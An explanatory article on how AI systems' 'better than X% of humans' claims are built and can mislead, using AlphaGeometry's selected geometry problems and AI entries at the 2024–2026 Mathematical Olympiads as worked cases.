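# Human-percentile claims in AI evaluation: how selected problems and altered test conditions shape them

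## What a human-percentile claim consists of

A human-percentile claim places an AI system's test result among the results of people. Sometimes it names a percentile, as in "better than 90% of candidates", but more often it takes the form of a medal, a pass, a rating or a statement that the system matches experts. Companies, newspapers and official bodies all describe AI progress this way. The press release for the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), listed gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and science results above those of PhD-level experts among the advances of 2025. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a model from the Chinese company RedNote had earned full marks at that year's Olympiad.

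Someone outside the field who hears that a model scored 87% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for AI systems, cannot tell whether that is exceptional or what any graduate student would score. A human rank shows how the model compares with people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, consider this comparison especially important for policymakers and the general public, who have a sense of what people can and cannot do.

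Forecasters and legislators have also built human ranks into their definitions. The criteria for Metaculus' forecasting question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) include a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted when AI would outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee" in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress, Sanders and Casar propose to outlaw systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, but their summary does not specify which humans or which tests.

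Most benchmarks have no human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found a baseline in 146 papers and none in 305.

### The parts of a claim

A human-percentile claim has five parts: a set of problems, the conditions of work, a grading rule, a reference population, and a mapping from scores to ranks. A well-run contest, such as the 2026 Olympiad, fixes all of them in advance. The Olympiad's problem set consisted of six questions worth 7 points each, 42 in total, which contestants worked on in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The conditions of work include the time budget (how long each participant may work), the attempt budget (how many answers a participant may submit, with the best one counting) and the permitted tools. The grading rule specifies who marks the answers and what earns partial credit.

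The reference population is the group of people whose scores define the rank. At this Olympiad it numbered 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The contestants are teenagers whom their countries picked for their skill at this kind of problem, so a middling rank among them is far above average human ability.

The last component is the mapping from score to percentile, which depends on how ties are counted. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), contestants with 13 points rank 415th and those with 12 points rank 440th, so 25 people scored 13 and 227 scored lower. Percentile rank, in the strict sense of the share of the population scoring below a given score, is then 34.1% for 13 points. The Olympiad's own percentage column lists 37.8% because the organisers also count the ties. Most headlines omit the convention used, which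 changes the result here by nearly four percentage points.

A study can get one part of the claim right and another badly wrong. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents, set its test conditions with unusual care. Its human participants could question the same simulated business user as the AI agent, worked in the task's own development environment under a soft four-hour limit, and submitted their work to the same evaluation. They could also use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline is people with AI help. However, only two people attempted each task. It is useful to know that the AI agent trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, but a population of two allows only percentile ranks of 0, 50 and 100.

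*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) has the opposite problem. Its human scores are the official results of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and the AI's solutions went through the same official scoring. But the people had five hours per contest day for three tasks, while the AI had a single response per run. With no chance to revise, the AI may well have been at a disadvantage. Because of gaps like these, reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) recommend that evaluators disclose who the people were, how long they had and how their test differed from the AI's.

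### Five forms of the claim

A percentile rank compares a test-taker with other test-takers, while a pass mark compares the test-taker with a fixed standard. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) illustrates the difference with the driving test, where new drivers learn that they have passed but not how many people drive better. Likewise, an AI system that passes a licensing exam has reached a cut score, the minimum score for a label such as "pass". Passing doesn't show how many human candidates it beat, which could be very few where nearly everyone passes.

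Medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are coarse percentiles. Under the rules described in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), at most half of the contestants receive a medal, unless two thirds of the jury approve more, and gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The jury therefore chooses the cutoffs after seeing how that year's contestants performed. In 2026 it chose 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). This produced 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze medals, so gold medallists were the top 8% of contestants, and more than half of all contestants received a medal. If the bronze cutoff had been one point higher, 36 of them would have received no medal for the same work.

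Comparison with an expert average is probably the easiest form to misread. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, domain experts average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues cite models at 85–88%. A model can exceed the average by this much without beating nearly all experts. If half of the experts scored 95% and the other half 45%, their average would be 70%, but a model at 85% would still score below half of them. Sometimes the human figure is not an average at all. The widely quoted human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, came from one annotator who had trained on 500 images and labelled 1,500. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how researchers used that figure in 2015 to announce that their model was "the first to surpass human-level performance".

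A rating is a number on an Elo-type scale, like the one used in chess. Organisers infer it from finishing positions in contests, and it predicts who will finish ahead of whom. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A rating's percentile is the share of rated players below it. That share depends on who enters contests and keeps a rating, a different population from everyone who can program or play chess.

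The remaining form, the win rate, suits work that has no answer key, such as a legal memo or a slide deck. Graders compare one piece by a person with one by the AI, without knowing which is which, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the AI's. Ties matter even more here than in a contest table. If the AI wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 40, its win rate is below half, at 40%, if only wins count, and above half, at 60%, if ties count as wins.

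### When a percentile has its ordinary meaning

The condition that all of these claims must meet fits in one line of notation. Write F(x) for the share of the reference population that scores below x, and s for the AI system's score. The system's percentile rank is F(s). It has its ordinary meaning, the share of these people whom the system outperformed, only if s and F come from the same problems, the same conditions and the same grading. (A win rate belongs to the same family. If graders all judged quality alike, it would be the average of F(s) over the AI's pieces of work.)

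The calculation can be done even when the condition isn't met. Anyone can take a score from an untimed test with half of the questions missing, look it up in the table for the full timed exam, and get a percentage that looks credible. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They call the table of human scores "norms", and the Institute of Medicine warns against applying norms after a change in how the examiner gives the test. Extra guidance from the examiner can make a person look more able than they are, and leaving out the proper instructions or examples can make them look less able. Psychologists also ask whose scores are in the table. The testing standard quoted in *Norms and Standardized Scores* requires norms to refer to "clearly described populations".

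In AI research, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recommends much the same thing. In its protocol, people and AI systems receive the same tasks, instructions, response format and external tools, and researchers then calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms. The people are a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which would be far too weak a comparison group for most of the professional exams and contests in the headlines.

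When the condition fails, the claim is unsupported, but that isn't evidence that the opposite is true. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that comparisons on the language-understanding tests of its day were too uneven to give real evidence either that performance was superhuman or that people were still ahead.

### Selection, and an invented example

Besides test conditions and grading, a human-percentile claim involves a choice of problems. Selection by subject keeps only problems from one field, such as the geometry questions of an Olympiad. Selection by format keeps only problems the system can accept as input, as when Romero and colleagues excluded school-test items that required visual material. Selection by result keeps or drops problems according to who has already solved them. For example, *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat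 common falsehoods, includes 437 questions that were filtered using GPT-3's answers.

Selecting problems often makes a model look better against humans, but not always. Filtering problems against a model tends to make models look worse, including models not used as the filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) showed that the stronger the model used as the filter, the lower every tested model scored on the remaining problems. Selection by subject can also raise or lower a model's standing. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, which people find hard to tell apart, and removing the dog classes alone brings the best human labeller's error below 1.3%, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. Unless a model improves as much when those classes are removed, its rank among humans falls.

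An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an exam has six problems worth 7 points each, two of them geometry, and a system scores 13 of the 14 geometry points and 0 on everything else. If the geometry was so hard that very few contestants scored 13 or more on it, the system beats nearly everyone on those two problems. If the contestants' geometry scores come from the same conditions and grading, F(s) is a valid percentile, but only for geometry.

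On the whole paper, the system has 13 of 42 points, which is three below the 2026 bronze boundary and higher than the scores of 34.1% of contestants that year. Thirteen points on two problems must be a 7 and a 6, so the system has one complete solution. Contestants with 12 points and one complete solution received an honourable mention in 2026, so the system might earn one too, but not a medal.

Mixing the two is an easy mistake. Thirteen of 14 is 93%, and 93% of 42 is 39. On another of the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) pages, a contestant with 39 points ranks ninth in the world. The same two answers can therefore put the system 9th if somebody scales up the geometry score, or 415th if they count the zeros on the other problems.

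If the invented system instead scored 0 on geometry and full marks on the other four problems, it would have 28 points, enough for a silver medal in 2026 and one point short of gold. A test on geometry alone would still place it at the bottom. Whether 13 out of 14 is impressive also depends on which two problems are used. In 2026, all six members of the British team scored 7 on both problem 1 and problem 4, so a system with 13 points on that pair would have finished behind all of them, including the three who won bronze.

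## AlphaGeometry and the average gold medallist: one subject of the Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems in plane geometry, published by researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University in January 2024. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported as its headline result that the program solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, against 25.9 for the average gold medallist. A year later, a team including several of the same people scored the same program on every Olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. On that larger set, it was level with the average bronze medallist.

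The program combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to a problem's premises and derives every fact that follows. If the goal isn't among those facts, the language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The language model learned to do this from 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems, and adding the language model raised the total to 25.

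The engine works in a small formal language and can't read English. This selected the test problems by format, because the researchers could only use problems they could write in that language. The first version of the language had nine kinds of statement, such as that two segments are equal, that two lines are parallel or that four points lie on one circle. It couldn't be used to ask for the size of an angle, add up lengths, or describe what happens to one point as another moves. It also couldn't express geometric inequalities or combinatorial geometry. Trinh and colleagues could express 75% of the Olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems since 2000, and these became the 30-problem test set IMO-AG-30.

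### From contest marks to 25.9 problems

The human figure combines results from old contests, and no gold medallist ever sat these 30 problems as one paper. Each solution in those contests has a mark from 0 to 7. Trinh and colleagues divided the marks by 7, so a contestant with 4 points on a problem counts as having solved 0.57 of it. The gold medallists' figure is the sum of their average fractions on each of the 30 problems. This sum, 25.9, corresponds to a mean mark of about 6.04 out of 7. On the same scale, the average silver medallist has 22.9, the average bronze medallist 19.3 and the average contestant 15.2.

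The "average gold medallist" is a composite of medallists from more than twenty years, each of whom saw only the geometry problems from the years they competed. There were fewer than two such problems a year on average. Nobody has a score out of 30, so there is no distribution of human scores from which to calculate a percentile for AlphaGeometry's 25.

AlphaGeometry gets 1 for a proof and 0 for anything less, whereas a contestant can earn some of the 7 marks for a partial argument. This difference works against the program. If contestants also got credit only for a full 7, the medallists' average could not rise and would almost certainly fall, because every mark from 1 to 6 would become a 0.

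The choice of whether to count partial credit can change the result. If, in an invented case, eight out of ten gold medallists score 7 on every problem, one scores 4 and one scores 0, they average 0.857 per problem with partial credit, or 25.7 over 30 problems. If only full marks count, they average 24. AlphaGeometry's 25 is below the first figure and above the second. Counting a 6 as solved could raise the human figure again. Trinh and colleagues call theirs "only an approximate comparison", and a gap of 0.9 problems is too small to show that either side is ahead.

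AlphaGeometry solved all the geometry problems in the 2000 and 2015 contests, and the coach of the US team, who marked these proofs, recommended full marks. That comes to 14 of 42 points in each contest, which was enough for a medal in both years. It would not have been enough in 2026, when bronze began at 16 points.

### Counting the problems left out

The wider count comes from Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the paper on the program's successor. The Olympiads of 2000 to 2024 contained 45 geometry problems. The team turned them into 50 items, because the formal language forced them to split some problems in two, and named the set IMO-AG-50. The first AlphaGeometry's language covers 66% of it, or 33 items, and the program solves 54%, or 27. The 17 items that it could not attempt count as failures. (The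 earlier figure of 75% had a smaller denominator: 30 problems are 75% of 40.)

The paper gives scores on both sets. The last column below shows the difference, which is the score on the 20 items outside the original selection.

| | Original 30 | All 50 | The other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 | 7.8 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 | 11.0 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 | 15.0 |
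| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| AlphaGeometry2, one search tree | 28 | 38 | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry2, full system | 30 | 42 | 12 |

On the original 30 problems, AlphaGeometry scores 0.9 below the average gold medallist. On all 50 items, it scores 0.1 below the average bronze medallist. Both comparisons use the same program and the same method of scoring people.

The 20 omitted problems were harder for people too. Bronze medallists earned 64% of the available marks on the 30 included problems and 39% on the omitted ones, while gold medallists earned 86% and 75%. Leaving these problems out therefore raised everyone's percentage score, but it raised the program's far more, because the program solved only two of them.

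Whether an unattempted problem should count as a failure depends on the claim. If the claim is about how well a program searches for proofs once it has a usable problem, the 17 unattempted problems are irrelevant, and AlphaGeometry's record is 27 out of 33. For a claim about Olympiad geometry, though, they must count as failures, because a contestant who can't make sense of a question gets 0 for it.

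AlphaGeometry2, which also supplied the geometry in Google DeepMind's silver-level result on the full 2024 paper, has a richer language that can express moving points, sums of angles and lengths, and problems whose answer is a value. This raises coverage to 44 of the 50 items (88%). The system also has stronger language models and runs several kinds of search at once, sharing proven facts between them. It solves 42 items (84%), against 40.9 for the average gold medallist.

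That is a much better basis for a gold-medallist claim than the original 25 out of 30, but AlphaGeometry2's lead of 1.1 problems comes entirely from the 30 that the first system's language could already express. It is 4.1 problems ahead of the average gold medallist on those 30 but 3 behind on the other 20, where it is only one ahead of the average silver medallist. With a single search tree, as in the first system, it beats the gold average on the 30 problems but falls below it on all 50.

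The language still cannot express 3D geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or problems about n points, where n can be any whole number. This rules out six of the 50 problems, all because they involve inequalities or a variable number of points. Four of the six were problem 3 or problem 6, the last and usually hardest problem on each day of the contest.

Some items are only half of an exam question, so a program that proves one half gets credit for a full item. Chervonyi and colleagues don't explain how they divided a contestant's single mark between the two halves. The method could matter because the lead is only 1.1 items.

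### What an algebraic method from the 1970s adds

Three months after AlphaGeometry appeared, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tried a much older technique on the same 30 problems. The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published it in 1978. It gives every point coordinates and turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations. "AB is perpendicular to CD", for instance, becomes

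(x_B − x_A)(x_D − x_C) + (y_B − y_A)(y_D − y_C) = 0.

The method then uses algebra to check whether the conclusion's equation holds whenever the premises' equations do, except in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. It involves no learning and no search for extra points to add to the diagram.

Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, using an existing implementation and a limit of 48 hours per problem. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it, although their software could not express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. They also ran the method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, with a limit of five minutes per problem, and at least one of the two solved 21. Their title describes this combination as rivalling silver medallists, which slightly overstates the result, because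 21 is 1.7 above the bronze average and 1.9 below the silver one.

Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Adding them to AlphaGeometry's 25 gives 27, and on this basis Sinha and colleagues announced the first AI method to outperform an IMO gold medalist.

Wu's method, an algorithm from 1978 running on a laptop, practically matches the average Olympiad contestant on this test (15 against 15.2). The test's format helps explain this result. Wu's method can in principle decide any geometric statement built from equalities, and Trinh and colleagues note that algebraic methods are theoretically guaranteed to solve every problem in IMO-AG-30. Time and memory are the only obstacles. The benchmark's language describes equal lengths, equal angles and points on circles, which polynomial equations can represent, but it excludes inequalities and problems about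 n points. Requiring problems to fit this language therefore favoured those suited to algebra, although nobody chose the 30 problems for that reason. Earlier work had hinted at how well algebra suits such problems. Sinha and colleagues mention that Peter Novotný, in his master's thesis, used a related algebraic technique to prove 11 of 17 Olympiad geometry problems from 1984 to 2003, after adding by hand the conditions that exclude degenerate cases.

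Many contestants also solve geometry problems by calculation, using coordinates or complex numbers, but they have to write an argument that a marker can follow. Wu's method confirms that a theorem is true without giving a human-readable proof, so it is unclear how many points a marker would have given its two extra solutions.

Chervonyi and colleagues object that Sinha's gold-medallist claim rested on a subset of the Olympiad's problems. They are right, and the objection applies equally to the original comparison between AlphaGeometry and the gold average. On all 50 items, the two extra solutions from Wu's method would raise the first AlphaGeometry's score from 27 to 29, well short of the silver average of 33.9. For the combination to pass the gold average, Wu's method would also have to solve 12 of the 18 items that AlphaGeometry missed outside the original 30.

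### Translation and time

Contestants read the problem in their own language and have to work out what it means. For the 2024 test, people did this for AlphaGeometry and translated the problems into its notation. In easy cases this is clerical work, such as writing the premise that a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, as "a b = a c". In harder cases the translator has to restate the problem in another form or resolve an ambiguity, and Chervonyi and colleagues write that translation "demands significant background knowledge and problem-solving skills on its own".

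Translation can also make a problem easier. Problem 1 of the 2004 Olympiad asks for a proof that a point P lies between B and C. The translated version asked only for a proof that P, B and C are on one line, and AlphaGeometry's proof doesn't establish that P is between the other two. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge this, but they present the problem as a success because the proof also showed that one of the premises was unnecessary. In the contest, a solution would have had to prove that P is between B and C.

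AlphaGeometry2's rank depends on human translation of the problems. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, translate them, using several dozen hand-made translations as examples. It succeeded on 33 of the 44 expressible problems. Even if AlphaGeometry2 had solved all 33, it would have finished below the average silver medallist's 33.9. With automatic translation, the system has since solved the geometry problem at the 2025 Olympiad from its ordinary wording in 20 seconds.

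The contestants' time limit is hard to match. They have four and a half hours for three problems, an average of an hour and a half each, and no calculator. Trinh and colleagues estimated how much hardware AlphaGeometry would need to stay within 4.5 hours or 1.5 hours per problem. Their main run gave each problem four graphics processors and shared 10,000 ordinary processors among all 30 problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) puts the requirement for finishing in under 90 minutes at 246 processor cores and four graphics processors.

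A time limit means little for a program that can split its search among many machines unless the hardware is also fixed. The amount of search affects the score. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems when it kept 512 candidate lines of construction at once, but only 21, below the silver average, when Trinh and colleagues cut this to 8. Speed is no longer much of an objection on at least some problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2024 geometry problem within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the solution the full seven points.

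### Medallists are not the best geometers

The Olympiad awards medals for the total score over six problems, of which usually one or two are geometry. Gold medallists are therefore the best contestants overall, and some owe their medals to algebra, number theory or combinatorics. At the 2026 gold cutoff, a contestant with full marks on four other problems would have needed only one point from two geometry problems to win gold. The gold medallists' geometry average would include that contestant but exclude one who had perfect scores in geometry and no other points.

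If the same number of contestants were instead chosen for the highest geometry marks, their geometry average would be at least as high as the gold medallists', and usually higher. In a year with easy geometry, they might all have full marks. A program would have to beat this group to be called better than the best young geometers in the world.

As with the GPQA experts, a program can beat the medallists' average without beating most medallists, especially here, where it can tie with many of them. If six out of seven gold medallists solve a problem completely and the seventh gets nothing, their average is 86%, about what gold medallists earned on the original 30 problems. A program with a perfect proof outscores only one of the seven and ties with the rest, so its strict percentile rank among them on that problem is 14%. The real marks are surely messier, but because nobody can score more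 than 7 on a problem, an average this high leaves little room for a program to outscore many medallists.

### The case for the subset

Trinh and colleagues had good reasons to work with 30 problems. Existing benchmarks for Olympiad mathematics left out geometry because most geometry problems could not be stated in general-purpose formal languages such as Lean without a great deal of groundwork. Trinh and colleagues considered developing a complete language for geometry a separate and very difficult research project. They were studying how to find proofs without learning from human examples, and the specialised language they used let them check each step by machine and still produce proofs that people could read.

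This design is sensible for comparing one program with another. The researchers kept the problems they could translate for the program, whether or not it solved them, and included its five failures in the count. They published all 30 translations and found none of the problems in the training data. The methods ranked in the same order on a larger set of 231 problems, which included textbook exercises and famous theorems.

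AlphaGeometry, however, solved 98.7% of that larger set, compared with 83% of IMO-AG-30. It solved 45% of the 225 olympiad problems that Zhang and colleagues assembled for their rival system, TongGeometry. A ranking of programs can stay the same across different problem sets, but a program's rank among humans on one set can't be applied to another, and neither of the larger sets has a human baseline.

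The Nature paper described the result as performance on a test set of translated classical geometry problems and noted that the Olympiad covers three other areas of mathematics. News coverage left out much of this. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* omitted geometry from the headline, though the article specified it. The Decoder's *Deepmind's AlphaGeometry solves complex math and is a "crucial step" toward AGI* mentioned geometry but described the 30 selected problems simply as questions in the Olympiad.

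TongGeometry's developers later narrowed a similar claim. Their system solved all 30 problems, each within 38 minutes on a machine with a single consumer graphics card, and they announced in a 2024 preprint that it had outperformed gold medallists for the first time. The journal version, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), restricts the comparison to average top competitors "on this specific dataset". According to The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026), the researchers added that they "do not claim" to have surpassed the average gold medallist "in geometry generally".

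## Full Mathematical Olympiad papers from 2024 to 2026: the clock, the markers and the medal line

AlphaGeometry's rank among medallists depended on the choice of geometry problems. From 2024, AI companies attempted all six problems of the current Olympiad, so the choice of problems was no longer in dispute. People have since argued about how long the systems worked, who marked the proofs, and how much a medal meant that year.

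### 2024: 28 points and up to three days

Google DeepMind attempted the 2024 Olympiad paper with AlphaGeometry2 for the geometry and a new system, AlphaProof, for the other problems. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. The system generates candidate solutions, searches for Lean steps that prove or disprove each one, and trains on the proofs it finds. Google DeepMind ran this loop on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest. During the contest, the system spent some of its working time training on variations of the contest problems that it had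 generated itself.

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem on the paper, which only five of 609 contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the solutions under the Olympiad's rules and gave all four full marks. The gold medal threshold was 29 points, so a contestant with the same four solutions would have needed one more point, for partial progress in combinatorics, to win gold.

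The time limit matters much more than that missing point. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem in seconds, but AlphaProof's three solutions took up to three days. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand, as with the first AlphaGeometry.

The announcement doesn't give a separate time for each of those three, but we can work out limits for the score within the contest's sessions. It is certain that the geometry problem counts, for 7 points, and that at least one of the other three doesn't. If the remaining two were both solved in time, the total would be 21, a bronze medal and one point short of silver. If only one was, the total would be 14, below the bronze cutoff of 16.

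The lowest figure, 7, is the most likely. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the 2024 result had taken two to three days of computation. The silver-medal system would therefore probably have earned an honourable mention within the contest's time limit, the award for contestants who fully solve a problem but don't win a medal.

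### 2025: two scores of 35 and two sets of markers

By 2025 Google DeepMind's AI could finish within the 4.5-hour limit. The company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its general-purpose model that explores several possible solutions at once and combines them. The system read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points.

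OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model that had solved the same five problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, said the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. Gemini also had neither, according to Willison.

Olympiad coordinators, who also mark the contestants' work, marked Google DeepMind's proofs. OpenAI ran its own evaluation, in which three former medallists marked each proof independently and then had to all agree on the score, according to its statement in *openai claims imo gold medal*.

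IMO coordinators have marking schemes that outside markers lack. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 who blogs as vEnhance (2025), describes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* how the organisers prepare a scheme for each problem before the exam, with the points that typical kinds of progress should earn. Each country's leaders read their own students' solutions and discuss the marks with the coordinators. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has objected on his Xena Project blog that these schemes are unpublished. Private markers, however expert, therefore have to use their own judgement about how many points to deduct for a gap in a proof.

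That could have decided OpenAI's medal. Gold in 2025 began at exactly 35 points, so if a coordinator had taken one point off any of the five proofs, the result would have been silver.

There are still good reasons to accept the score. OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone could check them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), which otherwise plays down the result, says both companies' models solved the five problems "without a single logical gap". Mark schemes also matter most for incomplete work. A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* points out that a clean proof along expected lines is quick and easy to mark, while a messy or incomplete one forces coordinators to decide how serious each gap is. Five complete proofs therefore leave less room for disagreement than 35 points that include partial credit.

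Even Google DeepMind's claim to official marking was disputed. Luong and Lockhart wrote that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results, and they quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points. A grader at the contest, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that asking a few individual coordinators to check some proofs is very different from putting the proofs through a process that all the responsible officials have endorsed.

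The objection is to the word "official", not to the correctness of the proofs. More importantly, Luong and Lockhart themselves note that the organisers confirmed the answers were complete and correct but did not validate the system or process that produced them. Coordinators grading a proof can't tell from reading it how many computers worked on it or what material the model had available.

### What 35 points was worth

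The jury sets the medal boundaries each year. IMO's *Results* lists them, and the British Mathematical Olympiad supplies those for 2026. The last column shows what AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2's 28 points would have earned each year.

| Year | Gold from | Silver from | Bronze from | Share winning gold | 28 points earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 8.4% | Gold |
| 2022 | 34 | 29 | 23 | 7.5% | Bronze |
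| 2023 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 8.7% | Silver |
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 9.5% | Silver |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 11.4% | Silver |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 8.3% | Silver |

The boundaries move because the jury aims for roughly the same proportions of medals every year. Myers recounts that since 2015, jury members have debated and voted on the boundaries using charts that show how many medals each option would produce, but not the scores. This makes it harder to vote for whatever boundary suits one's own team. The jury does not break ties, so everyone with the same score gets the same medal.

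In 2025, 46 contestants scored exactly 35 points, the gold cutoff, according to a blog post quoted in a Hacker News thread started by ilreb. No other score was as common. Since 72 contestants won gold, 26 scored higher. The jury awarded 321 medals in total, and the target is to give gold to a sixth of medalists, or about 53 people. Because of the tie, the jury could give gold to either 26 people or 72, and 72 is closer to the target. With the higher cutoff, both AI systems would have received silver for the same proofs.

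The ties also affect the percentile. Of the 630 contestants, 558 scored below 35, 46 scored exactly 35 and 26 scored above it. This gives three possible ranks for an AI system with 35 points:

- If only the people it outscored count, 558/630 = 88.6%.
- If half of the ties count as well, (558 + 23)/630 = 92.2%.
- If all of the ties count, (558 + 46)/630 = 95.9%.

A headline could therefore put the same result at the 89th, 92nd or 96th percentile. The system outscored 88.6% of contestants. In 2025, 11.4% of contestants received gold, the highest share since 1981, but some reports made the medal sound rarer. Luong and Lockhart wrote in their announcement that approximately 8% of contestants receive gold, which is about right for most years, and NDTV put the 2025 share at around 10%.

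So many people had 35 points because the paper contained five manageable problems and one extremely hard one. Epoch AI bases its criticism of the result on this, using Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the AI systems solved are rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth is rated 50, and Willison reports that only six contestants solved it. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other paper has had five problems rated 25 or lower.

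This left little chance of learning anything new about the models. Google had already announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five easier problems of 2025 were within the range AI had already reached, and the last was far outside it. Epoch AI concludes that the score puts AI's mathematical ability somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", which was already known. In its view, the result did demonstrate reliability, because the models got all five right with only one submission per problem.

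This argument is persuasive about AI progress, but it doesn't invalidate the human rank. The contestants sat the same lopsided paper, and 88.6% of them did worse. The uneven difficulty does make the rank coarse, because a contestant who could nearly solve the sixth problem and one who could barely manage the fifth might both finish on 35. Scores also can't be compared directly between years. AI's score rose from 28 to 35 points, but the hardest problem it solved in 2024 was harder than any it solved in 2025.

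### 2026: perfect scores, and a gold by one point

In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42. According to AFP's report in The Standard, the organisers released the problems to the companies only after the contestants had taken the exam, and the companies had to submit their solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention during testing and that the organisers graded its submission.

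Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42 points, the maximum. A perfect AI system would outscore only the other 659, so the highest strict percentile rank possible on this paper is 659/666, or 98.9%.

NVIDIA's official entry that year is less spectacular but much better documented. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, report 30 points from the Olympiad's own graders, one above the gold cutoff. Their system earned full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. The four complete solutions are worth 28 points, which is silver, so the gold medal depends on the two points awarded for partial progress under the mark scheme.

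The system also scored its own work as it ran, and a separate jury of three AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic marked the proofs afterwards. Both scores were roughly 32 points. The two points above the official score all came from problems 3 and 6, where the models gave flawed arguments more than the one point each that the official graders awarded. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. If so, adding more AI markers may not fix the error, because the new ones could miss the same flaws.

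A two-point marking error can change a medal. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, describes a private test of eight models on the 2026 problems, with AI models marking the proofs blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model with publicly available weights, scored 30, one point above the gold line, at a cost of 12 cents. If Cline's markers were as generous as those that assessed NVIDIA's entry, the official score would have been 28, which earns silver. Only official marking could confirm the medal, but a one-point margin is too small to support a claim of gold when the markers may be off by two.

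Stricter marking can also change the medal. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave 7 points only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. Other AI models audited the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Under that rule, NVIDIA would presumably lose its two single points and drop from an official gold to a silver.

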